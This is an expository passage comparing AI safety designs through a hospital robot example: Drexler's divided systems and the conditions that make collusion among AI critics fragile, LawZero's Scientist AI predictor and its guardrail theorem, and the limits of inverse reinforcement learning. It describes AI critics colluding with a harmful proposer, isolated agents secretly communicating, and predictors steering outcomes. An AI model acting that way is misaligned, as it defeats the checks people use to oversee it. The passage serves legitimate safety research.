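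A service that can only rearrange timetables poses no serious alignment problem, and the hospital may be quite happy with it, but Soares has larger tasks in mind. He expects that an AI system's abilities will eventually extend far beyond its training while its good behaviour does not, and that people will need something powerful to prevent a catastrophe. A service that could help with that, perhaps by inventing a new technology, would have to plan and to solve problems unlike any in its training, and these abilities are what make a system dangerous.

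Soares also thinks Drexler is avoiding the central problem, and that undivided systems will outperform people using divided ones. He warns that his summary may misrepresent Drexler, and he gives the proposal only a few paragraphs.

The charge of irrelevance doesn't apply to the open agency model, since any role can be filled by an extremely capable model. A capable proposer could still be misaligned, but Drexler argues that the hospital does not need to trust it. A proposer that aims to harm patients can only write a plan, and the plan does harm only if the critics pass it, the pharmacist picks it and the auditor doesn't object. If the critics are as capable as the proposer, they should pass a harmful plan only if they fail to notice the harm or decide to help the proposer.

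Drexler agrees that someone may build a dangerous undivided agent. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), he argues that this risk would remain even if researchers knew how to align a superintelligent agent, because other people could be careless or malicious. He would use powerful divided systems to prepare defences before such an agent appears. Soares doubts there will be time, so they disagree partly about how fast and how suddenly AI improves.

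### When collusion is fragile

Drexler disputes the common assumption that highly capable AI systems would inevitably collude against humans and so make checks and balances among them useless. He says that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him around 1990 to publish his reasons. He lists six conditions that make collusion easier, each with an opposite that makes it harder.

| Easier | Harder | In the hospital |
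|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | Several critics read each plan |
| Partial collusion is enough | One defector ruins it | One well-supported warning stops a plan |
| Similar systems with shared histories and aims | Different histories and opposed aims | Critics come from other developers, who train them to find faults |
| Free communication | A few narrow channels | Critics receive the plans and nothing else from the proposers |
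| Repeated decisions that the others can observe | Single decisions, mostly hidden | Each review starts without memory of the last |
| Common knowledge of the situation | Little shared knowledge of it | Critics do not know who else will read the plan |

Drexler adds that developers who want accurate answers already have reasons to take most of these measures, including using varied models, independent critics and limited connections. He claims only that arrangements that prevent collusion are possible and practical. If he is right, collusion is not inevitable, but a hospital still has to know whether its own arrangement prevents it.

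The number of critics matters much less than their independence. Suppose each critic has a 50% chance of staying silent about a harmful plan. If five critics decide independently, all five stay silent about 3% of the time (0.5<sup>5</sup>). If they are copies that always decide alike, the chance that all five stay silent is still 50%. Copies might not need to exchange messages to collude, because each could predict what the others would do by considering what it would do itself.

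Drexler holds that one model can fill every role and that differences between models protect against collusion. These claims are in tension, because a system that uses one model for every role loses much of that protection. Different prompts and further training can make copies of a model behave differently, but a developer who relies on this would have to measure how differently the copies behave when a plan is harmful.

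Limits on communication can fail too. In August 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported that supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI evaluation had communicated with one another. The hospital should have someone try hard to pass messages between its critics before it treats them as separate.

### How a group can drift

The reader who asked what the open agency model adds also raised a worry that applies even if no system colludes or lies. This reader argued that the individual agents might all be mostly aligned, but the group would still face pressure in bad directions, such as an "immense" pressure for larger budgets. Someone replied that logs would expose a deceptive model and people would stop using it. The reader answered that they had already assumed the agents were honest, and that their worry was about the system as a whole.

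In the hospital, managers might give more robots to the executors that complete the most deliveries. A critic that finds many faults delays projects, so at the next renewal the managers might replace it with one that finds fewer. The auditor might report delivery times, which are easy to measure, but not the minutes nurses spend unloading robots, which nobody records. After five years, the hospital could have a large delivery operation with weak critics and a growing budget, even though every system kept to its task and time limit. Companies and markets drift in similar ways, often without anyone planning the result.

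Drexler concedes much of this. In his 2019 report, he says that societies and organizations may be drawn towards instrumental goals such as acquiring resources, and he lists preventing agent-like behaviour in groups of services as a subject for further study. *Role Architectures* compares AI models to domesticated species, which people spread because they like them, and which include harmful plants like tobacco as well as corn. In *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), he warns that new combinations of modules can bring new risks, and that a model that only coordinates others could direct enormous resources despite having few abilities of its own.

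The conditions against collusion don't help much, because drift requires no secret agreement. Nor do time limits on tasks, because the harmful selection happens between tasks, when managers decide what to renew. The hospital would need an auditor whose funding does not depend on the delivery operation. It would also need measures, such as missed doses and nursing time, that the people running the operation cannot drop.

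### The forecast and the systems of late 2026

Drexler's 2019 report came out shortly before GPT-2, an early large language model from OpenAI, and he admits in *Orchestrating Intelligence* that he had no idea how strong and general such models could become. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023) makes the same criticism at greater length. Its author read the report as describing a world where developers train a new model from scratch for every task in the economy. Instead, developers trained a few very large foundation models and adapted them to many tasks. A commenter on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* went further and argued that AI was heading towards one huge system that acts as a unit.

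Drexler replies that general models make specialization easier, and that directing other systems is itself becoming a specialized job. One of his examples is Stanford's Biomni, in which a language model directs 150 biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. He also expects smaller models to have an advantage because they take less computing to train. The computing needed grows with a model's number of weights times the amount of training text, and developers increase the two together, so it rises with the square of the model's size. The computing used to train one model with 500 billion weights could therefore train 100 models with 50 billion each, which would have ten times as many weights in total. This calculation leaves out the work of gathering expert data for a hundred subjects and sending each question to the right model. Drexler acknowledges both tasks and thinks they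 explain why specialized models had achieved relatively little by 2025.

By late 2026, general models fill many different roles and often work in large teams. Drexler was right that people would do difficult work by dividing it among many AI systems, but he underestimated how similar those systems would be. This matters for safety because his argument against collusion relies on the systems being varied as well as numerous, and copies of one model are not varied. A hospital that buys a planner, a critic and an auditor may be buying the same model three times. It should ask which model fills each role and test the critic on plans with known faults, including faults the planner has made.

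## Separating prediction from the choice of actions

Drexler's safeguards mostly limit what each AI system may do, while LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, wants to change how developers train the model itself. Its founder, the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, believes that a model can learn to predict what will happen without preferring any outcome, much as a weather model has no preference about the weather. LawZero calls the proposed system Scientist AI. The proposal is the strongest current claim that developers can build understanding separately from preference.

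*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) described an early version with a world model, which would generate theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which would use the theories to answer questions. By March 2026, LawZero had divided the system differently. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson et al., 2026) describes a generator, which suggests explanations and arguments, and an estimator, which gives the probability that a statement is true. The world model is now implicit in the estimator, and the generator puts parts of it into words when someone asks a question. An engineer who wanted a better world model would therefore have to replace the whole estimator.

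### One question about a route

Suppose the hospital asks how likely the robot is to touch a patient if it takes the ward corridor at 9:30 tonight. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call the system that estimates this probability a predictor. They would train it only on records that separate facts from claims, a step they call contextualization.

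| Original record | What the predictor trains on | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| A laser reading | The scanner measured an object 80 cm wide by door 6 at 21:14 on 3 March | Fact |
| "Corridor clear after nine" | A nurse wrote in the ward log on 3 March that the corridor is clear after nine | Claim |
| A sign on a trolley: "Robots must use the corridor" | A sign on a trolley, photographed on 3 March, had these words on it | Claim |

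Direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proven statements count as facts. Almost everything else is treated as a claim with a source and a date. A robot that reads an instruction on a sign then has evidence that someone wrote it, but no reason to obey it.

The predictor has to infer whether the corridor really is clear after nine. Suppose it starts with a 20% chance that patients often walk there at that hour. If they do, the scanner detects someone on 60% of passes, and if they don't, on 10%. One detection raises the estimate to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.08) = 60%. If nurses write notes like this one 90% of the time when the corridor is clear and 50% of the time when it isn't, the note then lowers the estimate to about 45%. If they copy the sentence from a policy document every night regardless, the note doesn't change the estimate, however often it appears.

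Bengio and colleagues want the predictor to apply Bayes' rule, starting from a prior P<sub>0</sub> that favours simple causal explanations and updating on the whole dataset D<sub>n</sub> at once. This gives the posterior P<sub>n</sub>(·) = P<sub>0</sub>(· | D<sub>n</sub>). Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly, so a neural network learns to approximate it.

LawZero forbids any training signal that depends on what happens after someone uses a prediction, and calls this consequence invariance. If engineers rewarded the network for fast deliveries, it could learn to understate the risk of contact, because the robot takes the shorter corridor when the risk estimate is low. The rule also stops engineers from choosing between saved versions of the network by their performance on the ward. The hospital may record tonight's round, but the record can be used only as another observation in the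 data for a later training run.

The generator then proposes statements that might matter, such as "a patient is standing behind the linen trolley". Suppose the predictor gives this a 20% chance, and puts the chance of contact at 10% if it is true and 0.1% if it is false. The overall chance of contact is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 0.1% = 2.08%. With the hospital's usual penalties, the corridor scores about 3.8 and the lift 4.8, so the planner chooses the lift. The robot chose the corridor earlier, when its world model lost track of the patient.

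The design by Fornasiere and colleagues does not require the generator to be honest. They say a misleading argument does little damage if the predictor judges it neutrally. Omissions are harder to deal with. If the generator never mentions the patient behind the trolley, the predictor may well leave the estimate at 0.1%. The design makes the generator consider whether each relevant recorded claim is true, but this helps only if someone has recorded a claim about the patient.

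Finally, ordinary code around the predictor, called the scaffold, selects what to release or do. It uses the predictor to estimate how much an action would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p / (1 − p)), compared with doing nothing. If the chance of contact is 0.1% when the robot waits and 2.08% when it takes the corridor, the difference is about 3.1. If the hospital had set the limit at 1, the scaffold would block the corridor route. The rule assumes that doing nothing is the cautious choice, which is not the case when, for example, a ward is waiting for insulin. Bengio and colleagues say that such situations need separate analysis.

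### What the formal argument proves

The formal argument, which LawZero announced in July 2026, concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor even though nobody rewarded one. Designers name a harmful event H. A predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail (the check on log-odds) would raise the log-odds of H by more than a set limit, compared with never answering.

Training reduces a loss, which measures how far a predictor's answers are from P<sub>n</sub>. Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into narrow bands of similar loss. R<sub>shell</sub> is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band among randomly initialized networks, before training starts. C<sub>bad</sub> is the most that training can multiply this share within a band. The theorem states that at every step of training,

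P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C<sub>bad</sub> × R<sub>shell</sub>.

If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training multiplies that share by at most a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous one is at most one in a million. The proof is that no band can have a dangerous share above C<sub>bad</sub> × R<sub>shell</sub> after training, so the average over all bands can't either. The safety case depends on both numbers being small, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither can be computed directly in practice. They also say that the theorem is only algebra once the reader accepts the limit on what training does.

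They expect small numbers because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. They imagine a predictor screening messages from a mental-health chatbot that slowly harms 100 healthy users. For each user, the predictor would have to wrongly approve about 100 risky messages. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 0.01<sup>10,000</sup>, or 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. Random initialization would practically never produce such a predictor, and training doesn't reward moving towards one.

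### Testing the assumptions

The theorem is about harms that need a sustained pattern of errors, so it does not cover the hospital robot's most likely accident. One wrong estimate about one patient is enough to cause a collision. Bengio and colleagues exclude such honest, uncoordinated mistakes from the theorem's scope.

For harms within scope, the doubtful step is treating errors as independent. The theorem does not assume independence, and the chatbot calculation uses it only to give a sense of scale, but the intuition that dangerous predictors are rare relies on something like it. Errors in neural networks often have a common cause. Suppose 1% of predictors mistake people in wheelchairs for furniture. Each of these would underestimate the danger in thousands of encounters, so the chance of the whole pattern is 1%, not the 10<sup>−20,000</sup> that independence would imply. Bengio and colleagues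 say in an appendix that dangerous predictors can be far more common if harmful errors align with changes to the network that barely affect its loss. They also require safety questions to make up a minimum share of training, which should expose an error as broad as the wheelchair one if some of the questions involve people in wheelchairs.

R<sub>shell</sub> is also hardest to measure at the low losses of well-trained predictors, where it matters most. Almost no randomly initialized network has a loss that low, so researchers can't simply sample untrained networks from the relevant band. They can search the band for dangerous predictors, and finding many would refute the claim, but failing to find any would not establish it.

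C<sub>bad</sub> could be large if whatever makes a network good at prediction also tends to make it pursue goals. Some researchers worry that training can produce an inner optimizer, a process inside the network that searches for ways to reach a goal nobody gave it. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a predictor would still need a coordinated set of false harm estimates, which they expect to be rare at any level of loss. This seems a reasonable guess, but it makes C<sub>bad</sub> depend on another number that nobody has measured. They propose testing whether quantities that training responds to, such as gradients, predict which networks are dangerous among those with the same loss. If these quantities predict this well, C<sub>bad</sub> could be large, though the test would not prove that it is.

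Consequence invariance also has gaps, because it prevents only some kinds of steering. Formally, it requires that swapping futures which the prior treats alike does not change how training behaves. In one of the paper's examples, a marker moves left or right along a number line, and the announced forecast can set the chance of a step in either direction anywhere between 25% and 75%. A predictor with this symmetry cannot push the marker towards +5 from both sides, because swapping left and right would turn that into a push towards −5. It can still push the marker towards 0, because the swap leaves 0 in place. According to the paper, the property is also difficult to test from a system's outward behaviour.

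Even a perfect predictor would match only what the data support. If the records come from adult wards, P<sub>n</sub> may be wrong about children. The theorem also uses P<sub>n</sub> to decide which predictors count as dangerous, so its safety guarantee doesn't cover hazards missing from the data. Small approved risks can also add up over 40 rounds a day. The paper says a developer must check or assume that P<sub>n</sub> is safe over a whole deployment.

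The claim that the predictor will be honest also assumes that the network will explain records by facts about the ward and not by habits in what people write. A toy experiment provides some evidence for this. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes training models on short sequences of two statements, where a false first statement makes a false second one more likely. A model can predict the second statement better if it infers whether the sequence is truthful, and the trained models learned to represent true and false sequences differently. But every question in the experiment had exactly one right answer and the errors were random, whereas on a real ward 50 nurses may copy the same false sentence from the same policy.

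A model's answers need not reflect what it has represented internally, a general problem researchers call eliciting latent knowledge. Bengio, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, argued that a system of this kind may withhold knowledge but will not lie. The 2026 paper says, more cautiously, that the problem is only partly solved and that after any finite amount of training the predictor may be overconfident on some rare questions.

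Experiments could settle some of this, but LawZero does not appear to have published results from a prototype. Bengio told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in April 2026 that LawZero would train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. It would also fine-tune existing open models, which is quicker but loses the mathematical guarantees. LawZero had raised about $35 million by then, and a frontier model would cost billions. LawZero plans to show its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026).

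### Predictions that change what they predict

Suppose the predictor announces a 90% chance that the hospital will run short of insulin tonight. Nurses respond by taking extra stock for their own wards, which makes the chance of a shortage 90%. If the predictor instead announces a 5% chance, nobody hoards, and the chance is 5%. Both forecasts are accurate, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one, but the choice affects whether patients get their insulin. If engineers reward the predictor for how well its forecasts match what happens, it might learn to give whichever forecast makes the hospital easier to predict.

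LawZero's remedy is to ask about each possible answer separately. If the system were to announce 90%, whatever it would otherwise have said, how likely would a shortage be? And if it were to announce 5%? An answer q to a question y in context x is consistent with its own effects when

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)).

Q is the predictor's estimate, Q̃ is the announced answer, and "do" means someone sets the announcement from outside. The predictor only answers these hypothetical questions, and the scaffold uses a written rule to choose among the consistent answers.

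The rule for picking an answer matters a lot. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest one that ignores consequences, such as picking the answer that commits least about the future. Bengio and colleagues would also allow the scaffold to pick the answer with the lowest predicted harm. In the insulin example that answer is 5%, which is surely what the hospital wants, but favoring less harm is a preference about the world. LawZero has moved that preference into the scaffold, where people can read it.

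Sometimes no forecast matches the probability that results from issuing it. If staff avoid the corridor whenever the forecast chance of crowding is 50% or more, the actual chance might be 10% after a forecast that high and 80% after a lower one. The closest possible forecast is then just under 50%, which is about 30 percentage points too low.

Fornasiere and colleagues admit that getting accurate answers to these hypothetical questions "remains an open problem". The hospital sees only what happens after the forecast it announced, so its records contain no direct evidence of what would have followed a different one. Bengio and colleagues suggest staging small situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. It is unclear whether skill at predicting those situations would carry over to the hospital's nurses and insulin.

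### Why not put the checker in charge?

A common objection to separate safety modules is that a module good enough to trust would make the rest of the system unnecessary. On this view, a hospital should not use a predictor to guard its robot unless the predictor can reliably tell a good route from a dangerous one, and a predictor that can do that should choose the route itself.

The usual reply is that checking can be much easier than proposing. A route with 20 junctions and three options at each has about 3.5 billion versions. Finding a good one may take a long search, but judging a single candidate takes one estimate. Fornasiere and colleagues point to the theory of proof systems, in which a limited verifier can benefit from the advice of a powerful but untrusted prover. On this view, the hospital needs the generator to propose options and the predictor to evaluate them.

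This reply is right about many tasks, but the comparison with proofs flatters the predictor. A mathematical proof contains everything needed to check it, whereas judging a route requires knowledge about trolleys and patients that the route does not contain. For something like a new drug, checking may take nearly as much knowledge as inventing it. (Some verifiers do use formal proof, but they need a mathematical model of the ward first.)

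The risk also grows with the number of proposals. Suppose the predictor wrongly approves one dangerous route in a million. A generator that suggests ten ordinary routes will hardly ever include one of these, but a search through billions could find thousands. This is a reason not to select actions by searching for the highest score from the predictor. It is also a reason to worry about a generator that learns what the predictor approves. Bengio told Wiblin that a single model would do both jobs by answering different kinds of question, so neither part would have a motive to defeat the other. But because they are the same model, the generator and predictor would still share any blind spots.

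### From predictor to agent

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that systems which only answer questions will lose out to systems that act. One reason is economic. If the robot has to wait for a porter to approve every turn, a rival hospital that removes the porter gets its medicines faster. The other reason is that an agent can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run and how long to think, so it may also become better at prediction.

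Scientist AI has, by design, the drawback that the second part describes. Fornasiere and colleagues explain that if two theories fit the past data equally well, the system averages over them and does not look for an experiment to decide between them. A robot unsure whether someone is behind the trolley could roll forward a metre and look, but the scaffold would have to start this, under rules that someone wrote in advance, because the predictor never would. Bengio and colleagues would let the scaffold search databases and run tools, as long as the results only inform the current answer and do not train the predictor to act.

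Bengio largely accepts the economic part. He told Wiblin that the world is "demanding and building" agents, and that his earlier talks had stressed non-agency too much. LawZero's first product is a guardrail. The next step is to turn the predictor into an agent by asking it how likely an action is to achieve the user's goal safely and acting on the answers. This takes very little extra code, which supports Branwen's point. Anyone else with access to the predictor could do the same and leave out the safety condition. LawZero would restrict access, and Fornasiere and colleagues would stop public users from asking how an agent would behave, because a prediction of what an expert chemist would do next is also a set of instructions.

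Bengio expects to extend the mathematical guarantees to agents, but LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) concedes that the formal case does not by itself cover larger agentic systems built on the predictor, or deliberate misuse. The extension looks difficult, for the same reason that Byrnes distrusted LeCun's planner. The theorem limits how often training will produce a predictor with a harmful pattern of errors. But an agent that ranks thousands of actions by the predictor's answers can go wrong without such a pattern, because it will tend to pick whichever action the predictor happens to be most wrong about.

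## Learning a preference model from what people do and say

Some of what people want from a hospital robot, such as not alarming patients, is hard to write down as a penalty. Engineers therefore try to learn it by watching what people do or asking them to compare options. Both methods produce what looks like a separate preference module, but it is harder to show that the module contains only people's preferences.

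### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, searches for a reward function that would explain a person's behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns a lot of reward under a given reward function. Behaviour cloning, a simpler method, trains a policy to copy the person's action in each situation (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*). If a hospital moves its pharmacy, a robot that has cloned a nurse's turns will probably go wrong, but one that has learned that the nurse wants short trips without collisions can plan a new route.

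Economists study the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest real application they know of is in Google Maps, where researchers used 110 million trips to fit a model of how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The model's recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%.

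To get from behaviour to rewards, the researcher has to assume something about how people choose. The usual assumption is noisy rationality, where better actions are exponentially more likely:

P(a | s) = e<sup>Q(s,a)/σ</sup> / Σ<sub>a′</sub> e<sup>Q(s,a′)/σ</sup>

Q(s,a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a in state s, the sum runs over all available actions, and σ sets how noisy the choices are. This model works well if mistakes are random, but people also make the same mistake repeatedly. For example, if builders closed a short corridor last year and a nurse still takes the longer route after it has reopened, the nurse will seem to prefer the longer route.

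### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can learn from a person's behaviour without assuming anything about the person's rationality. Their setting has a list of states, a list of actions, and the probability of each next state, but no reward. Any reward function R takes values between −1 and 1, and a policy π always picks the same action in a given state. A planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill, habits and biases.

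A person is then modeled as a pair (p, R), which is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the environment perfectly and knows what the person would do in every state, so collecting more data can't help.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

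Suppose a nurse walks through an empty corridor but goes around a crowded one. Let R be the reward function that gives 1 for doing what the nurse does and 0 for anything else. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three degenerate pairs, which fit the behaviour without usefully explaining it.

| Planner and reward | At the empty corridor | At the crowded corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, reward 0 everywhere | Ignores the reward and goes through | Ignores the reward and goes around |
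| Greedy planner, reward R | Through scores 1, around scores 0. It takes the higher and goes through | Through scores 0, around scores 1. It takes the higher and goes around |
| Anti-greedy planner, reward −R | Through scores −1, around scores 0. It takes the lower and goes through | Through scores 0, around scores −1. It takes the lower and goes around |

All three pairs predict the same behaviour at every corridor, and none does harm while its planner and reward stay together. But the hospital wants to take out only the reward and give it to the robot's own planner, which competently picks the option with the highest score.

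If the reward is 0 everywhere, all routes tie and the robot has no basis for choosing. With R, it copies the nurse exactly, including the nurse's mistakes. With −R, it takes the detour around the empty corridor, because going around scores 0 and going through scores −1. At the crowded corridor it drives into the crowd, because there going through scores 0 and going around scores −1. This is awkward for modular design, because the error has no effect until an engineer replaces one of the parts.

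### Why simplicity does not help

A learner that prefers simple explanations can still settle on a silly one, such as the anti-greedy nurse. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something, and show that the silly explanations are about as simple as an explanation can be.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces the nurse's behaviour in every situation is a million bits long. Running the planner on the reward in any compatible pair also reproduces that behaviour, so no pair can be much shorter than a million bits. A programmer can turn the million-bit program into any of the three degenerate pairs by adding a few lines, such as "ignore the reward" or "score 1 for whatever the nurse would do", so all three are close to the minimum length.

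The true pair is probably longer, because it also has to record which of the nurse's habits are mistakes and how bad they are. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but leave it as a conjecture, since nobody can define a reasonable pair precisely enough to prove anything about it. They note that human bias is intricate. For example, irrelevant numbers shift what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and may change their minds when someone argues with them.

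The problem of the sign doesn't depend on this conjecture. For any planner p and reward R, define −p as the planner that responds to a reward as p would respond to its negative. Then −p(−R) = p(R), so negating both the true planner and the true reward gives a pair with exactly opposite preferences but the same behavior. The program for this pair is only slightly longer, since it adds little more than two minus signs.

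Other versions of the simplicity rule fail too. If the learner has to choose the simplest reward, it will choose one that is 0 everywhere. If it has to choose the simplest planner, few planners are simpler than the greedy one. Counting running time as part of a program's complexity doesn't remove the degenerate pairs either. Someone could invent a programming language that expresses the true pair in a single character, but only if they already knew the true pair.

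Armstrong and Mindermann also work out how much this could cost. The regret of a policy is the reward it misses compared with the best policy:

Reg(π, R) = V<sub>R</sub><sup>*</sup> − V<sub>R</sub><sup>π</sup>

The regret of a policy π under a reward function R is V<sub>R</sub><sup>*</sup> − V<sub>R</sub><sup>π</sup>, where V<sub>R</sub><sup>*</sup> is the total reward the best policy would collect under R and V<sub>R</sub><sup>π</sup> is the total π collects. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved a bound on regret for agents with corrupted reward signals, and it also applies here. Whatever policy the robot follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

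This is because if R is possible, so is −R. Under R, the robot's regret is the gap between its policy and the best one. Under −R, the best policy is the one that was worst under R, so the regret is the gap between the robot's policy and that one. The two gaps add up to the full gap between the best and worst policies, so at least one of them must be half of that or more. If a trip involves ten free choices, each worth between −1 and 1, the largest possible regret is 20 points, and under some compatible reward the robot falls at least 10 points short of the best policy. This is a worst case and doesn't predict how a real robot would perform, but the robot can't rule it out without further assumptions.

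### Assumptions from outside the data

The theorem is compatible with people having preferences and with machines learning them. People constantly work out what others want. When a nurse walks halfway to ward 6, sighs and turns back, colleagues conclude that the nurse forgot something, not that the nurse wanted to walk halfway. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share what they call normative assumptions, about which wishes are likely and what a mistake looks like. These assumptions can't come from behavioural data alone. Even the sigh doesn't settle what the nurse wanted, because it is more behaviour, and an anti-greedy nurse would sigh too.

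Noisy rationality is one such assumption, and it rules out the anti-greedy nurse. A learner could also use people's judgements of one another's mistakes. The assumption about how people err therefore belongs in the module's specification, where a nurse or a psychologist can dispute it.

The assumption about people's rationality matters more when the system can influence the people it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of manipulative adverts. People see them and buy the product, and the system infers that they like it. The purchases show what people want if they remain rational under manipulation, but are evidence of harm if the adverts impair their judgement.

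Knowing how someone reasons could also help identify their preferences. In another of their examples, Alice holds a very strong poker hand, and the confident Bob can beat it only with one unlikely combination. Alice stays in. She may have worked out the odds and want the money, or she may have judged from Bob's manner that he has the winning cards and want to flatter him by losing. The action is the same in both cases, but the rewards are exact opposites. Seeing Alice's reasoning could show which reward she has, provided that the parts of it mean what they appear to mean.

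The observer may also not know what the agent believes. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that the observer knows an AI system's goal and that the system pursues it optimally. In their example, the system chooses treatments for a disease that blood pressure affects. Two different internal models match everything the observer has seen, but they favour opposite treatments once a second drug holds the patient's blood pressure at a fixed level. Rawat and Rust describe a case where economists could infer beliefs by assuming the goal. Professional tennis players presumably want to win, so the economists fixed winning as the reward, restricted the form the beliefs could take, and inferred what players believed about their own serves. Nobody can treat a nurse's goals as known in this way.

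*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines how accurate a learner's assumptions about people must be. If the learner assumes that people choose perfectly, no error in that assumption is safe. If it assumes noisy rationality, it can be wrong about the amount of noise and still rank policies correctly. But even a tiny error about how the environment responds to actions, or about how much people discount later rewards, can in the worst case produce a reward almost unrelated to the true one.

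These results concern what can be guaranteed, and typical errors may be much smaller. Skalse and Abate cite experiments in which a wrong model of behaviour caused large errors in the reward, but the errors shrank as the model improved. This is somewhat reassuring for a developer who keeps refining the model, but less so for one who has to certify the result, because human discounting doesn't follow the formula that most of these methods use.

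### When a learned reward transfers

Suppose the hospital accepts that its nurses are noisily rational and knows how much they discount the future. A smaller ambiguity remains. Take any function h that gives a number to each state, and change the reward to

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + βE[h(s′)] − h(s)

where β is the discount factor and E[h(s′)] is the average value of h in the next state. This change, called potential shaping, never alters which behaviour is best in the original environment. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a theorem that behaviour in one environment identifies a reward only up to such changes, however much data the learner has.

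Suppose h is 3 inside the service lift and 0 elsewhere, with no discounting. The shaped reward adds 3 points for entering the lift and subtracts 3 for leaving it. Every robot that enters also leaves, so the total reward for a trip stays the same, and the robot takes the same route under either reward.

Now the hospital moves the robot to a building where the lift doors often jam. The robot tries to enter, fails, and stays in the lobby. Each attempt takes a minute, for which the robot loses 1 point, but the shaped reward still gives it 3 points for the action of entering. The robot gains 2 points per attempt, so the reward gives it an incentive to keep trying all day.

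The shaped reward contains a fact about the old building, that trying to enter the lift works, so part of the world model is now in the preference model. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a reward "disentangled" if it gives the same best policy as the true reward across a whole set of environments. A hospital that wants to replace the world model and keep the preference model needs a disentangled reward.

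Rawat and Rust explain how economists usually remove the ambiguity. With two states and two actions, there are four unknown rewards, but behaviour gives only two probabilities. If the economist fixes the reward for one action in each state, two unknowns remain and the equations have a single solution. If the fixed values are wrong, the model still fits the behaviour perfectly but may make wrong predictions about a new environment.

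Observing the same preferences in different environments is a less arbitrary solution. Earlier researchers proved that an observer who knows the experts' policies exactly can identify the reward up to a constant from two sufficiently different environments. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that this much difference is not enough when the observer has only a limited number of demonstrations.

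Their counterexample has two states, and the expert wants to be in state 1. The expert's actions have no effect on the state in one training environment and a very small effect in the other. The opposite reward, which favours state 0, therefore fits the expert's behaviour in both almost perfectly, but it leads to bad choices in a new environment where actions matter. Similarly, watching nurses who have only one route to the pharmacy reveals almost nothing about how they feel about crowds.

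Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure how different the environments are, and prove that a reward transfers everywhere if the difference is large enough and the fit is close enough. They also prove that a reward from a single environment can transfer to slightly different ones. Skalse and Abate prove that no such guarantee exists, even for a tiny change in the environment. The results are compatible because Skalse and Abate also let the reward depend on the next state, which allows more ambiguity.

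In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose which environments to see demonstrations in. It first cycles through all the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly picks the one that should reveal most about the parts of the reward it is still unsure about. In their experiments, this method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than others to learn an equally transferable reward. A hospital could do something similar by rearranging trolleys and chairs and asking a nurse to make the same delivery each time.

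But Villin and colleagues assume that the expert is optimal apart from a known amount of noise, and the error grows in proportion to how far the expert falls short of this. They also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features from a list written in advance. If the list omits a patient's unsteady walk, no choice of corridors will reveal that nurses care about it. Extra environments also can't solve the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised, because the two minus signs cancel in every building.

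### Asking people to compare

Developers can also ask. They might show nurses two videos of the robot making a delivery and ask which they prefer. The Bradley-Terry formula turns these answers into scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r(A) − r(B))</sup>)

Suppose the reward model gives the lift route a score of 2 and the corridor route a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the formula predicts that a nurse will choose the lift with probability 1 / (1 + e<sup>−1</sup>), or 73%. If the nurse chooses the lift, the training loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If the nurse chooses the corridor, the loss is −ln 0.27 = 1.31. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the total loss over thousands of comparisons, which pushes the scores of preferred options up and those of rejected options down. If 73% of nurses prefer the lift, the difference settles at about 1.

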